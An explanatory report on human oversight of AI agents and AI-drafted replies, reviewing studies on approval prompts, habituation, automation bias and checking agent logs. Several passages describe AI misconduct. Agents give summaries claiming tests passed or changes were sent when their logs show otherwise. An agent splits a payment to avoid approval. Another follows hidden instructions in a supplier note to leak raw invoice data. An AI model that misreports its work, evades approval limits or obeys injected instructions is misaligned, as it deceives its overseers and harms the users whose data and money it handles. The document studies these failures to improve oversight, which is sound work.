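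The figures support the conclusion that manual approval, as people use it, sometimes fails to prevent serious damage. They are much weaker evidence that the automated reviewer is more than twice as safe, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### AI-drafted replies in hospitals

Clinicians answering patients' messages don't use most of the replies AI drafts for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, seven of them in hospitals' live record systems. All seven used GPT-4 inside software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. The clinician sees the patient's message with a draft reply and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank page.

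Clinicians started from the draft an average of 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the time in the three live deployments that reported this. The 17.5% rate later rose to 35.8%, after 17 nurses joined that deployment's 27 physicians. Clinicians in that deployment used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If the 2.6% and the 17.5% refer to the same set of drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used nearly as the model had written them.

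The 20% and 97% rates reflect different kinds of choices. A clinician who ignores the draft writes the reply as usual, which takes no extra work compared with before the tool. A programmer who rejects a command has to deal with an agent that has stopped halfway through the job. The law office will face the same difference. A lawyer can easily ignore a drafted reply, but if the agent has also prepared a case record and a calendar entry that depend on it, refusing one proposal means sorting out the others.

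A clinician can start from a blank page without reading the AI's draft, so low use of drafts doesn't prove careful review. Edits are better evidence of attention, but only to the parts that someone changed. In one deployment, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote much of the substance. Researchers need an experiment, such as a simulation with physicians, to find out whether clinicians catch the errors in a draft.

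In two deployments, the drafts did not significantly change reply time, and in one of them clinicians spent longer reading. Clinicians nevertheless reported less mental load and exhaustion. The models used are now several generations old, but *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers work up to September 2025, describes the same low adoption and an almost universal need for edits.

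Researchers at Dartmouth College have estimated how much editing physicians would need to do on replies to patients drafted by newer models. The university's July 2026 news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reported that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would spend writing the reply themselves. The researchers inferred this from the amount of editing and have not yet timed anyone. The hospital system that supplied the messages did not allow the researchers' models to be used on live messages.

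*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare each AI draft, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's reply to the same message. It measured precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies include, scored 20% on precision and 43% on recall.

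Those averages make the claim about time plausible. To send a ten-sentence reply, the clinician would read a draft of roughly 21 sentences, keep four, delete 17 and write six new ones. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two measures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. But the score weights additions and deletions equally and doesn't measure reading time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians have to edit less than 30% of them. He says colleagues already report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

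Much of this editing may be unrelated to errors, so a high editing rate can't be read as a high error rate. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's. Clinicians apparently differ so much in what they would say that even a competent colleague's reply would need heavy changes. Similarly, a lawyer who rewrites most of the agent's replies may only be putting them in his or her own style.

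Missing questions are a more serious problem than style. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special training did so in 2%. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. An intake agent could fail in the same way. If Ms Reyes had not said when her letter arrived, the reply would most have needed to ask her. A reviewer reading a polished draft without that question would find no wrong sentence to correct.

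### Routing court documents

Records of automatic routing are sparser. Palm Beach County's system for court filings, which has handled up to five million documents in total, runs 20 hours a day, according to Butler. The county moved the clerks who used to process documents into customer service and more complex work. There seems to be no published error rate for those documents. The Palm Beach County Clerk's own notice, *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025), mentions that the office also uses AI to review applications for indigency, in which people ask the court to recognise that they cannot pay, but gives no error rate for these either.

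An older figure comes from 2018, when the county tried the software on a limited number of document types and audited every document it sorted. Brunette, in *Humanizing Justice*, reports an accuracy of 98% to 99%. If that had held for all five million documents, the software would have made errors on between 50,000 and 100,000 of them, but a pilot on a few document types can't establish the rate for everything a court receives. The percentage also doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong label from a filing that reached the wrong desk.

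The number of documents also overstates how much the software did alone. A slide from eFileTexas (2023), the Texas electronic filing service, put Palm Beach County's "hands off" share at over 40% of filings, which suggests people still handled part of the process for many of the rest. The share may have grown since.

Courts in Texas use similar software to check whether filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* reports that the software was right about 60% of the time before it had learned from local data. Staff reviewed its decisions and sent back corrections, and accuracy rose to almost 95%. The court had started with a single case type, so it could measure the early errors before expanding.

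At first the software also ran at weekends. Staff arrived on Monday to find two and a half days of approved filings to review, and told the court they always felt behind. The court now runs the software only during working hours. The lawyer who found thirty proposals on Monday had the same problem, because the office's agent works all weekend.

As the Texas software improved, staff spent less and less time reviewing its output. This saved work, but the court had also used their corrections to learn what the software was getting wrong. If a new type of filing arrives and accuracy drops, fewer people are now looking at the decisions that would reveal the drop.

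## Experiments on people approving an agent's actions

Researchers can plant requests they know to be harmful and measure how many of them people approve. Such experiments matter for most agents on sale. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 products and found that 15 prompt a person to approve individual actions while the agent works.

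### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

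Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points.

Anthropic also reports that the software blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the software allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
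|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the human and the software, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. That is six more than with the software alone and 800 more than with the human alone.

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the software allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused 13.6% of them, or about 16. Chance would not usually produce a gap this large, so some commands were probably hard for both. This weakens the case for a second reviewer, who is most useful for catching what the first one misses. But the testers were answering ordinary prompts, and someone who saw only the requests the software was unsure about might do better.

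Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the software blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A person therefore takes over in the sessions with the most blocked actions.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was randomized. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group and lower its refusal rate even if nobody had tired. Fatigue can't explain most of the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

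The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of browser warnings that had the same problem. In one, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. Programmers protecting their own files might therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

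Other features of the design may have raised the refusal rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look ordinary, like a wrong date in a calendar. The study also covered only coding, so it can't show how often a lawyer would miss an error in a legal deadline.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the software refused harmless prompts. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score as one who recognised 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and software that blocked everything would score 100%. The comparison therefore shows how many dangerous commands each stopped, but not how well each distinguished them from safe ones.

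Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the software missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. Willison points out that even on Anthropic's own figures, 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone through. Even with these caveats, the human refusal rate would have to be several times higher in real work before manual approval could count as a reliable safeguard.

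### Why people stop reading prompts

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Researchers studied it in security warnings long before anyone had to approve an agent's commands.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, combined brain imaging and eye tracking with field experiments. Over three weeks, users heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing appearance. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes related imaging research in which repeated warnings produced less activity in the brain's visual processing centre. Attention recovered after a period without warnings. If part of the decline happens in perception, before a person weighs any risk, telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to prevent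 it.

Habits can also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the buttons emphasised a free choice. Böhme and Köpsell think that years of licence agreements had trained users to accept anything that looked similar. People may therefore answer an approval prompt reflexively the first time they see it if it has a familiar grey box and an "Allow" button, which would fit the low refusal rate among testers who had seen few prompts.

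But people do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt collected data on more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers in May and June 2013. Users continued past 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. They continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

Among Chrome's connection warnings, users were quickest to dismiss the most common type. Certificates from an unrecognised issuer caused 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of these issuer warnings. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. Users clicked through about half of all issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, but took 2.7 seconds to click through the same share of expired-certificate warnings.

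Frequency may not be the only cause. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before, so it is more surprising. Connection warnings often come from harmless server faults, whereas warnings about malicious software were almost always correct, so users may have learned which ones to heed. An agent's permission prompts have both problems, since they are frequent and usually concern something harmless.

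Something similar may be happening to people who review agents' code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents on GitHub. They approved 30.1% of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

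Better code could also explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments, and the agents were updated during the study. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, but they had no measure of code quality, so their data can't rule out better code. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because its planted commands were dangerous whether they came early or late.

### Fewer prompts did not help by themselves

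An office might respond to habituation by asking for fewer approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment that compared approval of every action with two ways of reducing approvals. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

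One group approved or refused all 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. A second group answered only ten prompts, including all seven cases of overreach, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. The second group approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the first. Yan did not test this difference formally, and it could be chance. But there is no sign that fewer prompts helped, even though a much larger share of them deserved a refusal. The session lasted about eleven minutes, which may have been too short to cause the fatigue that shorter queues are meant to prevent.

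The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests they were asked about (66.8%). The rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

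Some of these approvals contradicted what the same people had said before. In 56 cases, a participant told Yan that the agent should never take an action, then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved 24 of those 56 requests. Yan can't conclude that writing rules made people more permissive, because this group's approval rate excludes requests that a "never" rule stopped. Not all overreach was harmful. In the first group, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

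Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrow standing permission, for instance to send messages to one person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so it isn't good evidence that the user wants the agent to stop asking.

### When the last step looks harmless

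Some requests would get past even a careful reviewer, because the approval prompt leaves out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

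The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. In a cumulative violation like this one, the last step looks permitted on its own, but the steps together produce a forbidden result. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

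Several actions can together break a rule even when no file is hidden. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent split one payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. This worked every time until the simulation limited the combined amount. In the law office, the agent could copy its notes on a conflict search, which name other clients, into an "intake summary" and ask to send it to Ms Reyes. A lawyer who saw only the file name and her address would have no reason to refuse.

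Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to make such cases visible. It follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own records instead of the agent's description, and check again if any of them change.
- Combine the pending action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement of the consequence.
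- Link each claim to the recorded events behind it, and mark missing evidence as missing.

For the invoices, the screen shows the restriction "summary totals only". Just above the buttons, it also shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. This is not labelled as a violation, so the reviewer still has to check it against the restriction.

The software can show this statement because it records what the agent reads and writes. It links each file the agent creates to the history of everything that went into it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw rows even if it is renamed. This can overstate the connection, since an agent may read data without copying it. The user study assumed that the statements on the screen were correct, but in a separate software test, the monitor that produces them missed some violations.

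### Better judgement or more refusals?

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each person to one of four approval screens. Each participant made 12 decisions, six about harmful requests and six about harmless ones, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the recipient and file. The third also included the user's restriction and a complete log in time order. The fourth, called the ledger, presented the same facts as the third but connected them.

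| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | d-prime | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

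Approvals of unsafe requests fell at each step, but so did approvals of benign ones. Participants might simply have become more suspicious. The d-prime column, calculated from the published counts, helps to separate suspicion from better judgement:

d-prime = *z*(benign approval rate) − *z*(unsafe approval rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the short description, *z* is 1.38 for benign requests and 0.13 for unsafe ones, so d-prime is about 1.3. A reviewer who approves both kinds at the same rate has a d-prime of zero, whether that rate is 10% or 90%. In this model, a reviewer who only becomes stricter approves fewer of both kinds and keeps the same d-prime.

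If the people with the short description had become strict enough to approve only 24.2% of unsafe requests, without getting better at recognising them, they would have approved only about 71% of benign requests. The ledger group approved 85.8% of benign requests, which suggests that the fuller screens improved people's judgement as well as making them more cautious.

The evidence that the ledger improves on the log is much weaker. By the same calculation, log users as strict as the ledger group would have approved about 98 of the 120 benign requests, only five fewer than the ledger group did. The d-prime values are also less precise than they look, because they treat all decisions as independent although each participant made twelve. Even assuming independence, the gap between 1.6 and 1.8 is smaller than its standard error. Hossain and colleagues used a model that allows for repeated decisions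 by the same person, and estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval includes no effect, running from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact details of the action, and then the restriction and the full log. Each of these two steps cut unsafe approvals by 11 or 12 percentage points. The median decision took more than twice as long with the log as with the short description. At these speeds, the lawyer's thirty proposals on Monday would take about eight minutes with short descriptions, 19 with full logs and 17 with the ledger. The ledger's nine extra minutes seem reasonable for an office, but the same slowdown across hundreds of prompts a day would probably lead people to go back to approving actions without reading them.

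Participants had the most trouble with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead.

### How many prompts, and what to put in them

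Even with the short description, participants in the ledger study refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, although many of the violations were harder to see than a clearly dangerous command. The two studies used different people, tasks and screens, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that half of the requests in the ledger study were harmful, while Anthropic's testers met a single planted command among many ordinary prompts. Finding problems often gives people a reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation is likely to become the main risk when violations are rare.

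When violations are rare, a reviewer may also refuse far more good requests than bad ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are bad. At the ledger group's rates, a reviewer would stop about eight of the ten but also refuse about 140 good requests. Few offices would tolerate that, and the reviewer would probably start approving more requests, good and bad. Better prompts therefore need to be paired with a shorter, more relevant queue, so software or fixed limits on the agent's access should handle most harmless requests before they reach a person.

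The simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* partly supports this. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones mattered, although the researchers had to assume how quickly people tire. A relevant queue isn't enough, because participants in Yan's second group still approved nearly half of the overreach in theirs.

A better approval prompt needs more than exact details. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that doesn't show a reviewer what the script will do. Likewise, a calendar prompt that shows only "17 December" gives the lawyer nothing to check the date against. It should also show 8 September, when Ms Reyes received the letter.

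The two experiments are fairly strong evidence against relying on a long series of bare prompts. They don't show how well a good prompt works after fifty others, because the ledger study stopped at twelve decisions and Anthropic did not vary what its prompts showed. An office could test this by planting a few errors in its own queue, some early and some late, and counting how many of each its reviewers catch.

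## Experiments on people checking finished drafts and activity logs

Finished drafts and activity logs, which record the steps an agent took, give reviewers more to read than permission prompts do, and usually more time to read it. Researchers have planted errors in both drafts and logs and counted how many of the errors people found.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to handle 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending, and four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, the physicians missed two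 thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four.

One message described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, but the draft treated it as a stomach bug. Only five physicians flagged this, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The other faulty drafts misspelled a medicine, gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Like the Dartmouth draft that did not ask about pregnancy, the stomach-bug reply may have contained no false sentence. A reviewer could catch the error only by going back to the parent's message and considering what else could explain the symptoms.

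Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. The near-universal editing that Guo and colleagues found in live clinics is therefore weak evidence that clinicians catch errors.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use. Most were, since 14 of the 18 had no planted error. But all except one physician had just sent at least one reply containing an error.

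With only 20 participants, a miss rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%. The simulation is good evidence that practising physicians often overlook serious errors in plausible drafts, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often. Four errors are too few to rank the kinds that people miss. The physicians all worked in one hospital system, and no patient was waiting for the reply. All of them worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one.

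Human checking works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that the person who dictated a note remembers what they said, and a garbled word looks wrong on the page. Omissions may be harder to find, according to the same paper, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. In the law office, a paralegal who took Ms Reyes's phone call could probably correct a summary of it better than a lawyer who had only the summary.

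### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described it in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and other psychologists who studied automated cockpits distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though better information is available. The lawyer makes this error if he accepts 17 December even though the letter that started the time limit is in the file. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. The office makes this error if no alert appears and so nobody looks for Ms Reyes's enquiry.

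The usual explanation is that people rely on the machine's output instead of looking at the evidence themselves. Trust, workload and the system's past accuracy affect how much they do this. A reliable system can make the problem worse, because people who check its work rarely find errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

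This experiment is better evidence than the physician simulation that the machine's suggestions changed people's answers, because the same people saw both right and wrong suggestions. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The percentages don't carry over to real clinics, because the suggestions were simulated and users would probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

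### Long logs and reasonable steps

An agent's log may run to dozens of steps, each with text and a screenshot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research on how people check such logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records what it does.

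Participants in the opening study ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the correct total. On another task, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

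Participants described the logs as verbose and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

The next study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a cited summary that linked statements to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each display, so some of the gap may reflect errors that were easier to spot.

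When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". Comparing the agent's steps with one's own is a sensible test, and it exposed some errors, such as a missing step, but it can't detect a sound method carried out badly. A short list of steps omits the details that would reveal the mistake. For Ms Reyes's deadline, the steps would be to read the message, find the time limit, count ninety days and enter the last day. The list would be the same whether the agent entered the correct date, 7 December, or the wrong one, 17 December.

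The presence of evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted an answer because screenshots accompanied it, without opening all of them.

For the final study, the team linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the full log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the linked list. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The first two rows below show counts derived from the published averages.

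| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants would otherwise have rejected. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The rise in confidence is the clearest result, but its interval only just excludes zero.

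The green ticks probably contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's log even where it was wrong, so a tick could appear beside a requirement that the agent hadn't met. An automatic version could make the same mistake if it relied on the agent's account. The time saved may still be worthwhile for a busy office, but reviewers who feel surer without being more accurate are less likely to ask a colleague or open the original letter.

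### Checking without finding the defect

People's confidence was just as poor a guide when they could run and test the agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

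The team then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the program. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. In the other two, the code failed the checks and the problem was identified in a comment. The team told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

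Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues give no separate rate for visible failures but report that people readily identified them, which is unsurprising given the comment. The rate for silent defects ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% figure is specific to these six defects and is not a general rate for programmers.

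In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the compulsory checks, for instance by running the code again or asking the agent to review it. In 40 cases, they checked something related to the task's particular requirements. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and of those, they recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. Two other fixes came from less targeted checking or direct inspection of the code.

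One task involved a program that totals members' charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Similarly, a paralegal could confirm that the Reyes calendar entry has the right client and case and a ninety-day limit without comparing it with the letter.

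In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another, the rating was almost a point higher for the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so an office could not use these ratings to compare reviewers.

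Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time would have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking. An office that measures attention by counting clicks may therefore rate careful reviewers as inattentive.

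A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the pattern is suggestive at best. If it holds, reviewers won't stay alert for long after seeing one obvious mistake.

### What the agent's summary leaves out

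Many people do not read the log at all. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing what they finished. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) summarizes those interviews as showing that the developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb when they reviewed finished work. Developers often start with the agent's closing message about its own work.

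Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such messages with the logs of real coding sessions. The surrounding software records each tool call, so the log does not depend on the agent's account. Across 5,115 sessions, the average message referred to 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, so most omissions were unavoidable. They matter because a reader can't work out what is missing. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

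Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure accuracy separately from coverage, but the attempt failed. They used a model to compare each claim with the log, and it labelled 35.3% of claims unsupported. They then hand-coded 99 claims, sampled only from those that simple matching could not settle. They found support for 36, whereas the model had labelled 66 as supported, and the two sets of labels agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. The hand-coded share isn't a usable error rate either, because the sample left out the easier claims.

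One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only text searches and file reads. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the last command in its log only displays their status. The equivalent for Ms Reyes would be a summary that reads "conflict check clear" when the agent had searched only the staff directory, so a lawyer who relied on it would be approving a check that was never done.

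The paper also reports that summaries drift towards the agent's original plan when the agent departs from it. The measure compares the order of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, in the plan, the log and the summary. Part of the result comes from how this measure works. If the log contains every planned step in order, the summary can't score closer to the plan than to the log, because the log also contains everything the summary shares with the plan. As the log departs from the plan, it becomes easier for the summary to score closer to the plan. Some real drift may remain in the sessions with the largest departures, but the strength of the overall trend is a poor guide to how much.

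Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software mark any claimed outcome that has no verifying action in the log. They did not test whether reviewers would use these marks. The office could still require a stored search result for every "conflict check clear", and this requirement would not depend on a reader becoming suspicious.

### Remedies for automation bias

One remedy is to make reviewers reach their own answer before they see the agent's. The lawyer would read Ms Reyes's message, enter the last day for filing, and only then see the agent's date. If the two differed, the software would stop. This should catch the agent's mistaken date of 17 December, unless the lawyer makes the same counting error. It also takes about as much work as doing that part by hand, so an office could do this for deadlines but hardly for every reply.

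The evidence for having people make their own judgement first comes from simpler tasks than supervising an agent. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing functions", interruptions that make people think before accepting a recommendation. One asked for the person's own decision first. The interruptions reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people disliked the most effective ones. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for overseeing agents include protection against anchoring, the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of the judge-first method on how people check an agent's work.

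Researchers have tried placing sources beside an agent's claims, with weak results. In the Microsoft studies, the cited summary helped people recognise about half of the wrong answers, and the links in the final display did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. A link helps only someone who opens it, and it leads to the source the agent chose. One participant objected that citations steer the reader towards the agent's sources when others might disagree. This is less of a problem when checking a deadline, because the letter is the authoritative source and the reviewer needs to see only one line of it.

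Listing the agent's assumptions was more promising in the same studies. Participants praised the lists and sometimes used them to find errors. But the final display combined the assumptions with ticks, links and highlights, so its results don't isolate the effect of the assumptions.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about assumptions more directly. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group had to say what would happen if a key step changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither. The plans and drafts were fixed in advance, so the study did not test a working agent. Everyone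 had also seen and rated the draft before the questions appeared, so nobody judged independently.

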